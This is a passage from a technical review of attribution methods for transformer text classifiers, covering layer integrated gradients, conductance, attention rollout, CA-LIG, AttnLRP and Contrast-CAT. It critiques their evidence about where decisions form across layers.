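If the two retained words had equal weight, two layers would have a divergence of 0 if they shared both words, 0.5 if they shared one and 1 if they shared neither. On that rough scale, the most different pair of layers shared about 0.6 of their top two words on SQuAD and about 0.2 on DuoRC. The most similar pair on SQuAD shared nearly both words.

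Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the layers differ in their highest-ranked words, since the remaining scores are almost uniform. This is reasonable for the score distributions but not for the rankings. Four words with shares of 0.26, 0.255, 0.245 and 0.24 can reverse their order completely, for a tau of −1, while the divergence stays below 0.001. The order of the lower-ranked words could therefore have changed a great deal with almost no effect on the divergence.

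They also counted the kinds of words in each layer's top five. "Nearby words" are those within five words of the answer, and "question words" are words from the question that also occur in the passage. Layers are numbered from 0, as in the paper.

| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question words | SQuAD: nearby words | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question words | DuoRC: nearby words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
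| 0 | 27.0% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 35.1% | 17.9% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 14.7% | 11.6% | 36.3% | 16.2% | 28.0% |
| 8 | 30.8% | 18.9% | 12.1% | 40.4% | 8.5% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 34.3% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| 11 | 34.6% | 12.0% | 13.7% | 44.4% | 6.0% | 33.7% |

On both datasets, the top five tokens include fewer question words and more answer words in deeper layers. The shift is moderate. On SQuAD, the average number of answer words in the top five rises from 1.3 to 1.7, and the average number of question words falls from 1.1 to 0.6. The paper's claim that words around the answer also become more important with depth holds on SQuAD. On DuoRC, only the last layer supports it, because their share had fallen to 15.9% one layer earlier.

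Punctuation made up 5% to 12% of the top five tokens on SQuAD and 6% to 13% on DuoRC, with no steady trend across layers. These rankings therefore show no obvious parallel to the way decoder models store sentiment at commas, though the task and model were different.

For SQuAD questions such as "how many", the share of the passage's numbers that reached the top five rose from 5.6% at layer 0 to 15.5% at layer 11. Ramnath and colleagues find it puzzling that BERT attends to confusing numbers in its later layers and still answers correctly 87% of the time. Part of the increase may simply come from the correct answer, which is itself a number and which their description of the count does not exclude.

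Two features of the method make it hard to say how much of this is due to depth. First, a zero vector is a different baseline at each layer, since zero embeddings and zero states at layer 9 do not correspond to the same text. The output at the baseline, and so the total divided among the scores, can therefore change from layer to layer. Second, the scores are norms, so a word can enter the top five through large component scores that cancel out. The divergences also lack a control, such as the divergence for one layer under two baselines or in two separately trained models.

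It is also unclear whether layer 0 attribution is the same as input IG. The text defines a layer's scores by the vectors that enter it, which for layer 0 are the embeddings, but the algorithm's notation fits the vectors that leave it.

### Illustrations from single texts

The paper's worked example is a passage about the football club Polonia, which was relegated because of its "disastrous financial situation". The first three and last three layers all rank "disastrous" and "situation" highly, and the first three also highlight "relegated", "because" and "Polonia". The example agrees with the averages, but it is weak evidence for them because many examples chosen for display would also agree.

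The conductance maps in Captum's BERT tutorial cover one question, whose answer starts with "to" and ends with "kinds". For the answer's start position, many tokens have negative or near-zero scores in the first six layers, while "to" scores high, especially in the last two layers, and "em" scores high in the last three. For the end position, "kinds" scores positively at every layer and most strongly in the last two. The answer tokens gain weight in later layers, which matches the trend in Ramnath and colleagues' averages. But the question word "what" also scores high for the end position in the last eleven layers. Ramnath and colleagues could not have seen this because they scored only the passage.

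*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) applies IG to hidden layers for a different purpose. Its method, latent concept attribution (LACOAT), aims to explain a prediction by the sense in which a word is used, not just by the word itself. It first clusters the hidden states that a layer produces on training data, so that each cluster collects words in similar contexts. For a new text, IG with a zero baseline and 500 steps scores the tokens at that layer, and the method keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the attribution. A linear classifier assigns each kept token's hidden state to a cluster, and a language model describes what the cluster has in common with the text.

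Yu and colleagues give the example of a negative review classified by a RoBERTa sentiment model. At layer 0, the top token's cluster holds comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the top token belongs to a cluster of negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the top token is [CLS], and its cluster consists of [CLS] states from other reviews. Yu and colleagues present these changes as the evolution of concepts across layers. However, if the classification head takes only the final [CLS] vector as input, that is enough to explain why [CLS] ranks first at layer 12.

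Yu and colleagues also measured how often the top-scoring state fell into a cluster dominated by the predicted class. In the BERT sentiment classifier, the share rose from 32% at layer 9 to 99.6% at layer 10. In RoBERTa, it was already 99.6% at layer 9. They attribute the low BERT figure to a lack of clusters dominated by one class in the lower layers, so the jump could occur even if the same token ranked first at both layers.

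Their strongest result comes from the last layer of RoBERTa, where subtracting the average vector of the chosen cluster from [CLS] changed 44% of the sentiment predictions, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed 0.14%. The clusters evidently contain information the classifier uses. But this isn't evidence about token rankings, because IG can assign attribution to only one position at that layer.

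### Layer studies that use other scores

Hou and Castanon (2023) provide indirect evidence in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, using a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa. They multiplied each layer's gradient by its activations, without integrating, and converted the results into scores for the input words. They then revealed the words of a fully masked sentence from the highest score down. Accuracy averaged over the whole process was 0.832 for the ranking from layer 5, 0.854 for layer 6, 0.867 for layer 7 and 0.836 for layer 8, compared with 0.748 for a random order. Because the procedure was the same for these four layers, the different accuracies mean that the rankings must differ on at least some sentences, but they do not show by how much. The ranking from layer 0 gave 0.797, but without the conversion step, so the gap between it and the later layers is not purely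 an effect of depth.

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compute layer IG at every block of several classifiers and sum the components into token scores. They then combine these scores with attention gradients and multiply the results across layers. They compare the combined scores with the words that human annotators marked as decisive, so the comparison cannot show how layer IG rankings differ between layers.

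*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies IG between neighbouring layers of BERT. The output it explains is the distance that one token's vector moves from its baseline value at the next layer, rather than a class score. This gives a score for each pair of tokens within a layer. The scores describe where the contents of a state came from, but a token can contribute heavily to other states without mattering to the classification.

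### How much a ranking moves when the layer does not

Disagreement between attribution methods gives a sense of scale for these changes. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods on DistilBERT and on a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions. It uses two sentiment datasets and three of sentence pairs. For each dataset, it trains every model with three random seeds and explains 500 test examples per seed. The table gives the lowest and highest mean tau between IG and each other method across the five datasets.

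| IG compared with | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-SHAP, a sampling method based on IG | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model to masked copies of the text | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |

The Grad-SHAP row is the most useful for judging layers. Grad-SHAP estimates much the same integral as IG but uses randomly sampled points, and the study used the padding token as the baseline for every method that needed one. On SST-2, tau between the two was 0.97 for the BiLSTM but 0.50 for DistilBERT, where a quarter of all token pairs changed order. Much of the disagreement between the two methods may be sampling noise, so a tau of 0.5 between input IG and layer 6 of a transformer would not by itself be evidence that the layer had changed anything.

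Low tau values also overstate the disagreement between methods. For one SST-2 sentence, the average tau across all methods was 0.01, although nearly every method highlighted the word "technically". Jukić and colleagues use Pearson's correlation to avoid this weakness. But Neely and colleagues also calculated Pearson's correlations and report similar results, so changing the measure does not remove the disagreement.

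The evidence on individual choices is patchier:

- **Baseline.** This can be a large effect. Switching from [PAD] to [MASK] changed Enguehard's masking results for BERT far more than small reorderings among unimportant words could. Suzuki and colleagues found that the baseline for attention was the dominant factor in whether their scores for the parts of a layer agreed with those for the whole layer.
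- **Number of steps.** Mersha and Kalita report stable trends with 25, 50 and 100 steps. That may not hold for a zero baseline just before layer normalisation. A small completeness error is not enough to rule out a wrong ranking, because errors at different tokens can cancel in the sum.
- **Combination rule.** The example above proves that a reversal is possible, but there seems to be no published measurement of how often one occurs at each layer.
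- **Training seed.** Neely and colleagues average over their three models and do not compare them with each other in these figures. Captum's tutorial contains a hint that the effect may be noticeable. Its commentary on the start of the answer singles out the word embeddings of "em", "##power", "what" and "?", none of which appears in the top five printed above it. The commentary was perhaps written for a differently fine-tuned model.

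### The measurement that is missing

No published study appears to report rank correlations between input IG and layer IG across the layers of a current text classifier. Ramnath and colleagues used a model from 2018, a question-answering task and a measure that is barely affected by the order of unimportant words.

A direct measurement would take one fine-tuned encoder and several hundred texts of varied length. It would explain the same logit throughout, sum the components at each position, and use one baseline text, whose hidden states would serve as the baseline at every layer. Tau and top-five overlap would then compare input IG with each layer, with and without special tokens. The same run would need comparisons that change only one thing:

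| Rankings compared | What differs |
|---|---|
| Input IG with 100 and 200 steps | Numerical error |
| Input IG with [PAD] and [MASK] baselines | Baseline |
| Input IG in models from two training seeds | The trained model |
| Layer IG at one layer, by sum and by norm | Combination rule |
| Input IG and conductance at each layer | Attribution target |
| Conductance and layer IG at the same layer | Path through the hidden space |

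Only the comparison of 100 and 200 steps measures pure noise. If it gave a tau of 0.95 while input IG and layer 6 gave 0.4, numerical error could not explain the disagreement between input IG and layer 6. Rankings from different baselines or seeds can differ and both be right, because a new baseline changes what the attributions are measured against and a new seed produces a different model. These comparisons still show whether changing the layer matters more than choices that papers often mention only in passing.

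The comparison would take a modest amount of compute. For 500 texts, 28 layers and 100 steps, layer IG takes 1.4 million gradient evaluations. Conductance takes 50,000, because a single backward pass through an interpolated text gives the gradients at all layers. The comparison should stop one layer below the top for a classifier that uses only [CLS], but it could include the top layer for a mean-pooled version of the same model.

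## Can scores from hidden layers be carried back to the input words?

A score at one position in a middle layer covers all the information that attention has gathered there from other tokens. To assign these scores to input words, one has to trace each score back through the lower layers to the tokens it came from.

For conductance at a full cut, the grid of flows carries the hidden-layer scores back to the input words exactly, and the result is always input IG. Other methods that link hidden scores to words give a different map because they replace these flows with something else.

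### Tracing by multiplication

One shortcut is to calculate separately what share of each hidden state came from each word, then multiply the hidden scores by those shares. If the shares for each state sum to 1, the word scores add up to the same total as the hidden scores, so completeness still holds, but how that total is divided among the words can still change.

In the "not good" network, the hidden unit at "not" has a conductance of −1/6 and the one at "good" has −5/6. The first unit depends only on "not", so only the conductance of the second, $h_2 = g(1-2n)$, has to be divided between the words. Applying IG to the value of $h_2$ gives −1 to "not" and 0 to "good", so "not" receives all of that conductance. Applying IG to the distance of $h_2$ from its baseline value gives each word half.

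| How the score at "good" is shared out | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flows (input IG) | −5/6 | −1/6 | −1 |
| IG of the unit's value | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| IG of the unit's distance from baseline | −7/12 | −5/12 | −1 |

The exact flow averages the product of two gradients along the path, whereas the shortcut multiplies their separate averages. The word "good" raises $h_2$ on the first half of the path and lowers it on the second, so its average effect on $h_2$ is zero. But the output is more sensitive to $h_2$ later on the path, so the two halves don't cancel in the exact flow.

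### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, uses attention weights as the shares. As Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AttnLRP*, the method averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix $\bar A$, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together from the bottom up:

$$R_k = (I+\bar A_k)\,R_{k-1}, \qquad R_0 = I .$$

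The [CLS] row of the final product gives a score for each word. Suppose that in layer 1 "but" attends only to "superb", that in layer 2 [CLS] attends only to "but", and that every other position attends to itself. If we add the identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix and divide each row by 2 so that it sums to 1, rollout gives [CLS] a weight of 1/2 on itself, 1/4 on "but" and 1/4 on "superb", which reaches [CLS] only through "but".

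Rollout gives the residual connection and attention equal weight, although Kobayashi and colleagues found that the residual connection dominates in BERT. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, the MLPs and the classification head, so its map is the same for every class. Han, Lee and Lee (2025) confirmed this in *Contrast-CAT* by ranking the tokens of reviews for two different classes. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 1.00 on all four datasets.

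Chefer, Gur and Wolf made rollout class-specific in 2021. They combined the gradient of each attention weight with a relevance score propagated down from the output, and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers. In the test by Han and colleagues, tau between classes fell to between 0.06 and 0.34. An added normalisation keeps total relevance constant during the relevance pass, but the final map does not conserve it. Achtibat and colleagues point out that the map approximates the mean of the squared relevance, which is no longer a share of the output.

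### How CA-LIG combines the layers

Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG), which Mersha and Kalita proposed in February 2026, keeps the gradient-weighted rollout but replaces the propagated relevance with layer IG.

At each block $b$, the method first computes layer IG with a zero baseline and 50 steps, and sums the components into one score $R_t$ per token. It then rescales these scores to a common range. (The method's equations call for symmetric min–max scaling, while the experimental settings mention division by the sum of absolute values.) Next it takes the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score with respect to every attention weight in the block, multiplies it by the rescaled token scores $N(R)$, averages over the $H$ heads and adds the identity matrix:

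$$\bar A^{(b)} = \frac1H\sum_{h}\Bigl[\lambda\,\nabla A^{(b,h)}\odot N(R) + (1-\lambda)\,N(R)\Bigr] + I .$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\lambda$ controls how much the attention gradients matter. Mersha and Kalita use $\lambda = 1$ throughout, which removes the second term. The method then normalises each row and multiplies the blocks' matrices into one matrix $C$. Positive entries of $C$ count as support for the class and negative ones as opposition.

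Only the layer IG scores of the first step are complete, and even their total differs between layers because of the zero baseline. The rescaling then discards the totals, and the attention gradients change the proportions. If row normalisation means dividing by the row's sum, every row of $C$ sums to 1, whether the text raised the logit by 0.1 or by 10. Mersha and Kalita describe the maps as "relevance-conserving" in their introduction, but when comparing their method with others they claim only approximate conservation.

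To be chained together, the matrices would also need to describe how much of each layer's state came from the layer below. But the layer IG scores and the attention gradients both measure effects on the final output, so they already include everything the upper layers do. Multiplying by the upper layers' matrices counts those layers again.

The multiplication can also lose the sign. Consider the states that enter layer 12 of a [CLS] classifier, and suppose for simplicity that the attention weights and the gradient $u$ of the output with respect to the attention result stay constant along the path. If the baseline value vectors are zero, a word with attention weight $\alpha_j$ and value vector $v_j$ has the layer IG score $\alpha_j\,u\cdot v_j$. The gradient with respect to its attention weight is $u\cdot v_j$. Their product is

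$$\alpha_j\,(u\cdot v_j)^2 ,$$

which is never negative. If "slow" has weight 0.25 and $u\cdot v = -2$, its layer IG score for the class "positive" is −0.5, but its fused score before rescaling is +1. The word that argued against the class now supports it. A real network is less tidy than this, and some products will be negative, but a negative entry in $C$ is not a reliable sign of opposing evidence.

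The published order of multiplication, $C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$, is also a problem. Each matrix has rows for the tokens that receive information and columns for the tokens that supply it, so the top layer should come first, as it does in rollout. In the example with "but" and "superb", the published order gives [CLS] a half, "but" a half and "superb" nothing, because it omits the indirect route. The code may well use the right order.

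### Ordinary IG is not a final-layer method

Mersha and Kalita motivate CA-LIG by saying that IG is typically computed only at the final layer and so misses how relevance develops through the earlier layers. This confuses the output being explained with the features that receive the attribution scores. Ordinary IG differentiates the final output with respect to the input embeddings, and each of those gradients passes through all twelve layers of BERT.

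Their own example shows this. In a short positive review, IG gave moderately negative scores to "this" and "movie". IG on the final hidden states of a [CLS] classifier would have given every word a score of exactly zero. They also criticise IG for giving [CLS] too much weight, but a baseline that keeps [CLS] in place would avoid this.

Ordinary IG shows that "superb" raised the logit, but not whether the information reached the classification head directly or through the position of "but".

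### The evidence for CA-LIG

On text, Mersha and Kalita compared the top-ranked tokens with the passages that human annotators had marked as reasons for a film's rating. They measured the overlap for the top 5% to 50% of tokens using token-F1, which combines the share of selected tokens that the annotators had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method selected. CA-LIG consistently scored higher than IG, rollout and the other baselines. This shows closer agreement with human readers, who may rely on different words than the model does.

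The tests that change the input use images. Mersha and Kalita had a vision transformer classify pictures as they either deleted the highest-ranked patches, 5% at a time, or restored them to a blurred image. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence falls quickly as patches are deleted and rises quickly as they are restored.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
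|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, which weights activations by gradients | 0.424 | 0.374 |
| Standard relevance propagation | 0.448 | 0.437 |
| IG | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

CA-LIG clearly beats IG here. But the method of Chefer and colleagues, which uses attention gradients and rollout but not layer IG, achieves 65% of the improvement on insertion and 83% on deletion. Layer IG accounts for at most the remaining 0.050 on insertion and 0.022 on deletion. Mersha and Kalita repeated their experiments ten times but report no spread for these figures, so it is hard to tell how reliable these remainders are.

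They also traced CA-LIG through the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier for one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing". The scores were low in layers 1 to 4, with a small rise at layer 4. They then climbed to a peak at layer 8, dipped at layer 10 and reached their maximum at layer 12. In the middle layers, the scores moved away from "was" and towards "absolutely" and "amazing". Average attention to [CLS] hardly changed.

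Mersha and Kalita match these phases to earlier findings that BERT handles syntax in its lower layers, semantics in its middle layers and the task in its top layers. To support this, they multiplied each layer's hidden states by the weights of the classification head and found a similar profile, again with its maximum at layer 12. But training fitted the head to the output of layer 12, so a maximum there is expected for any sentence. The CA-LIG peaks are also open to doubt, because a layer's total depends on what the network outputs when that layer's states are zero. Besides, one sentence is too little evidence to settle the matter.

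### Attribution from one layer to the next

Suzuki and colleagues address the part that CA-LIG leaves out, namely how much of a state at one layer came from each state at the layer below. As all the token vectors that enter a layer move from a baseline to their actual values, their method, LIG, explains the distance that the outgoing vector $z^{\mathrm{next}}_j$ at position $j$ has moved:

$$\mathcal L_j(\alpha) = \bigl\lVert z^{\mathrm{next}}_j(\alpha) - z^{\mathrm{next}}_j(0)\bigr\rVert .$$

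By completeness, the scores of the input tokens sum to the full distance. Dividing each score by that distance gives shares that sum to 1, and these shares could in principle be chained from layer to layer.

Suzuki and colleagues tested the accuracy of such chaining within single layers. They computed one set of shares from the layer's input to each attention head's output, and another from the heads' outputs to the layer's output. They multiplied the two, summed over the heads, and compared the result with the shares computed directly for the whole layer. They measured the difference as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares, averaged over all layers and positions of BERT-base on 1,700 sentences.

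The result depended heavily on the baseline for the whole-layer shares. When every position started as a copy of token $j$, the best chain had a distance of 0.214. When every position started from zero, the best distance was 0.769. A third version, which started from copies of token $j$ but estimated that token's own share separately, gave 0.784. Suzuki and colleagues warn that the distances can only be used to rank chains under the same reference, because the reference also changes the scale.

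The gap probably arises because the chain runs through the attention heads and leaves out the residual connection, which carries token $j$ past them. With copies of token $j$ as the baseline, that token doesn't change, so its own share is zero in both the chain and the whole-layer calculation, and the omission has no effect. With a zero baseline, the whole-layer shares include what the residual connection carries, but the chain does not. If the chain understated a token's share of its own next state by 0.75 and spread the difference evenly over 20 other tokens, the distance would be 0.77.

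If this is right, the good result shows that the chain reproduces the relative contributions of the other tokens. The missing part matters most for tracing a score back to its word, because a state's own content travels mainly along the residual connection. The test also covers only single layers, so it doesn't measure errors over twelve layers.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and passes it backward one operation at a time, producing scores for hidden layers and input words in the same pass. Each operation has a rule for dividing what it receives among its inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation, which means that the scores in every layer sum to the logit. It also reports that early versions for transformers applied the rules inside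 attention but not to the MLPs.

AttnLRP, the version by Achtibat and colleagues, covers all the operations:

- A linear layer divides relevance in proportion to each input's term in the sum. If $z = 3x_1 + x_2 + 1$ and both inputs are 1, a relevance of 5 becomes 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and the constant absorbs the last 1.
- An activation function applied to single units passes relevance through unchanged.
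- A product of an attention weight and a value gives each factor half. IG does the same for $xy$ with a zero baseline.
- A normalisation passes relevance through unchanged. This has the same effect as holding its denominator constant, the change that Ali and colleagues made to gradient × input.
- A softmax uses the gradient at the actual values and lets a constant absorb what is left over.

The word scores therefore sum to the logit minus whatever the constants absorbed. Achtibat and colleagues regard this as conservation, because each constant can be treated as an additional input. They accept the leak at the softmax because preventing it can lead to division by zero. A softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ instead of 0, so forcing all relevance onto its inputs can assign some to an input that is zero, and the next rule down then divides by that zero. For LLaMa 2-7b on one text, the scores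 lay between −4 and 4 with the leak, and between about −10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> with either of two stricter rules.

To test the word scores, they replaced token embeddings by zero, once from the most relevant token down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the area between the two curves of the logit. The classifier was LLaMa 2-7b with a linear head fine-tuned on IMDB reviews:

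| Method | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 1.72 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 |
| IG | 1.23 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 |
| Random order | −0.01 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 |

The standard errors are about 0.05, so AttnLRP's lead is not chance. But IG used only 20 steps and 16-bit arithmetic, on a model that normalises the input to every block. If the baseline was zero, 20 evenly spaced steps are too few for such a model. The same settings gave erratic results on a question-answering dataset. IG's top token lay in the correct answer 68% of the time for Mixtral 8x7b and 10% for Flan-T5-XL, where a random choice gave 3%.

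AttnLRP's hidden scores are useful on their own. The language model Phi-1.5 continues the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues used the scores for this prompt to find an MLP unit in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When they switched that unit off and amplified a unit for sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with a candy store.

### Contrast-CAT and real texts as references

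Han and colleagues don't trace anything back. Contrast-CAT adds up the scores that a position receives at all layers, on the assumption that each hidden state still belongs to its word:

$$I_i = \sum_{\ell} \hat\alpha^\ell_i \;\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^\ell_i}\cdot\bigl(A^\ell_i - R^\ell_i\bigr) .$$

Here $A^\ell_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ of layer $\ell$, $\hat\alpha^\ell_i$ is the average attention to it, and $f_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. The reference $R^\ell_i$ is the hidden state at the same position in another text for which $f_c$ is below 0.001. The method resembles layer IG with a real text as its baseline and a single gradient instead of the integral. It does not conserve total attribution, and it counts the same information again at every layer.

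The results depend strongly on the choice of reference text. On SST-2, Han and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability over a range of cut-offs. The drop was 0.654 with references from other classes, 0.433 with random references and 0.089 with references from the same class. The last figure is low because IG divides the difference between the two texts' outputs among the tokens, and texts from the same class have nearly the same output. With AttCAT, an earlier method that uses no references, the drop was 0.461.

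Part of Contrast-CAT's lead over other methods comes from selection. It makes one map for each of 30 references, removes the top-ranked tokens of each map one at a time, and averages only the maps whose removals lower the predicted probability the most. The test in which it then does well also removes top-ranked tokens. The competing methods had no such selection step, and random references may not have had one either.

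The methods differ in cost as much as in what they conserve. The figures below are for one text and a 12-layer BERT:

| Method | What the word scores sum to | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Input IG, 50 steps | Output minus baseline output | 50 gradient evaluations |
| Attention rollout | A constant, whatever the output | 1 run of the model |
| Chefer and colleagues | No fixed part of the output | 1 run, a gradient and a relevance pass |
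| CA-LIG, 50 steps | No fixed part of the output | 600 gradient evaluations |
| AttnLRP | Logit minus what constants absorb | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
| Contrast-CAT | No fixed part of the output | 1 gradient, then up to 30 runs per token to select maps |

Contrast-CAT also has to store its references. Thirty references for 512-token texts take about 570 megabytes per class at 4 bytes per number.

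### Whether the detour beats input IG

Two of these comparisons include input IG, and it performs worse in both. These results are evidence against IG only as those papers ran it, one with a zero baseline and the other with 20 steps. A fair comparison would use enough steps and a suitable baseline, since the choice of baseline made a large difference in Enguehard's tests.

Even if a method that uses hidden layers won a fair comparison, the hidden layers might not be the reason. AttnLRP and gradient × input pass through the same layers, so AttnLRP's lead comes from its different rules for normalisation, softmax and products. Most of CA-LIG's lead on images comes from a scheme that it shares with Chefer and colleagues. An ablation that set all the token scores $N(R)$ to 1 and kept everything else the same could isolate the contribution of layer IG, but Mersha and Kalita do not report one.

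Contrast-CAT offers the most direct evidence for combining layers. Averaged over four datasets, its deletion score was 1.52 times as high with all layers as with the second-highest layer alone, although most of the gain came from the first three. The added layers were lower ones, whose states have mixed less information across tokens. Han and colleagues did not test the lowest layers alone or input IG, so the improvement may come from using layers closer to the input rather than from combining layers.

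The flows that conductance sums show both which words mattered and which positions in the hidden layer carried their information. The only approximation is the numerical integral. At each interpolated input, one takes the gradient at the chosen layer, sets it to zero at all but one position, and backpropagates it to the embeddings. Repeating this for every position of a 20-token text at 50 interpolated inputs takes 1,000 backward passes through the lower layers.

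## Can layer scores show where the decision forms?

Layer IG produces one set of token scores per layer, so one could compare layers to look for the depth at which the decision forms. "Where the decision forms" can mean several things, and different meanings can give different answers for the same text.

Suppose that in "slow but superb", layer 3's MLP adds "strong praise" to the hidden state at "superb", and layer 8's attention copies it to [CLS]. A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) could predict the class at [CLS] only from layer 8 onwards. At "superb", it might predict the class from the embedding, since the word itself is positive. Removing either layer 3's MLP or layer 8's attention would undo the decision.

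| Meaning of "where" | Answer in the example | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer at which one can read out the class | Layer 8 at [CLS], the embeddings at "superb" | Probes, the logit lens, early exit |
| The layer whose computation produces it | The MLP of layer 3 and the attention of layer 8 | Removing or replacing what a component adds |
| The positions that carry it at a given depth | "superb" after layer 5, [CLS] after layer 10 | Layer IG, conductance, replacing states by position |

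Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, came close to measuring all three, and the results differed. Six open-weight language models and their post-trained versions judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock used d′ to measure how well scores separated the two groups of texts. It is roughly the distance between the groups in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the scores put the groups in the wrong order. On short chat messages, probes two thirds of the way up the network had a median d′ of 1.35. A probe on the average input embedding reached 1.48, so the class was readable before the first layer. But the models' own answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average across all texts.

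To locate that drop in two of the models, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, and the results pointed to the weights of the early layers. Swapping hidden states between versions pointed to a different depth. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping the states at positions after the text, such as those of the question, transferred the change, but swapping the states of the text itself did not. These interventions locate a difference between two versions of a model, not the whole judgment. Even so, one could defensibly place the decision in the embeddings, in the early layers, or at the positions after the text from mid-depth onwards.

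### Why the totals cannot locate a decision

Split the network at layer $l$ into $H_l$ below and $G_l$ above, and let $b_l$ be the baseline at that layer. By completeness, the layer IG scores at a full cut sum to

$$T_l = F(x) - G_l(b_l) .$$

If the hidden baseline comes from running a baseline text $x'$ forward, $G_l(b_l)$ is always $F(x')$, so the total attribution is the same at every layer, as it is for conductance. The totals are therefore equally flat across layers whether the decision forms in layer 2 or layer 11.

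With a separate zero baseline at each layer, the totals do differ, but only because the baselines give different outputs:

$$T_l - T_k = G_k(0) - G_l(0) .$$

The text $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side. In BERT, its length has no effect either, because when every hidden state is zero, all positions hold the same vector and attention averages identical values. So for each class the model has one fixed curve over the layers, and a text can only shift the whole curve up or down. For example, if the totals for "positive" peak at layer 8 on a favorable review, they also peak there on an unfavorable one.

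A network with one hidden unit shows where such a difference comes from. Let $h = 2x + 1$ and $F = 3h - 1$, and use a zero baseline for both input and layer IG. At $x = 1$ the output is 8. Input IG gives a total of 6, because the output at $x = 0$ is 2. Layer IG gives 9, because the output at $h = 0$ is −1. At $x = 2$ the totals are 12 and 15. The layer total is always 3 higher because setting $h$ to zero removes the constant in the first layer, while setting $x$ to zero keeps it.

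### What the spread over positions can show

Although the total is fixed, its distribution over the positions is not. Here are invented scores for "slow but superb", with a baseline text run forward and a logit that rises by 3:

| Attribution target | [CLS] | slow | but | superb | [SEP] | Sum | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 5.0 |
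| Layer 6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Layer 11 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Layer 12 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The score collects at [CLS], as one would expect when a network gathers evidence. The last column, which ignores signs, falls from 5 to 3 because the evidence from "slow" and "superb" ends up in the same state and cancels. A profile of absolute values can therefore change with depth even when the signed total does not, but it mostly measures how much opposing evidence is still in separate states.

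When the classification head reads only [CLS], every other token must score zero after layer 12, so only the depth at which attribution shifts to [CLS] is evidence about the trained model. Even that depth doesn't show when the decision formed, because the hidden state at "superb" may have encoded the classification long before attention moved it to [CLS].

CA-LIG's scores rise to a maximum at layer 12, but this rise can't be taken as evidence that the decision grows across layers. Ramnath and colleagues expected the first layers to focus on question words and later ones on words that point to the answer. They rescaled each layer's scores to sum to 1, so layer totals don't affect their comparison. The growing share of answer words is therefore a real shift in how scores are distributed across words, although the study's zero baseline may still affect it.

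### The most useful layer for ranking words

Hou and Castanon looked for the layer whose scores best pick out the important words. To convert their gradient-times-activation scores into word scores, they used the language-model head from pre-training, which turns a hidden state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Pre-training fitted that head to the top layer, but they conjecture that it also works on lower layers, because every layer's output is approximately a weighted combination of the same features.

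The best layers of their RoBERTa classifiers were 5 to 8 for SST-2 and 6, 8 and 9 for AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. They also ran a hiding test, which masks words step by step and, like the revealing test, averages the accuracy.

| Ranking | SST-2, hiding (lower is better) | AG News, revealing (higher is better) | AG News, hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, without conversion | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
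| Best layer, with conversion | 0.609 (layer 7) | 0.895 (layer 6) | 0.739 (layer 6) |
| Input IG | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Random order | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

Hou and Castanon conclude that the information in later layers matters more for classification. That doesn't follow. The gradient at layer 7 covers only the layers above, but the states that it multiplies are the product of all the layers below. A layer can also do well because its scores convert cleanly into words. Near the top, most of the gradient falls on the one position that the head uses, and the state there may convert poorly. Input IG, which goes through the whole network, was slightly ahead of the best layer on one AG News test and well ahead on the other. (The IG scores came from separate software packages, and on SST-2 from a larger model.)

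The best layers are also chosen by their results on the same tests that are reported, which creates a selection problem. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, avoids this for its probes by choosing the layer within the training folds of a nested cross-validation.

### IG-Lens and the logit lens

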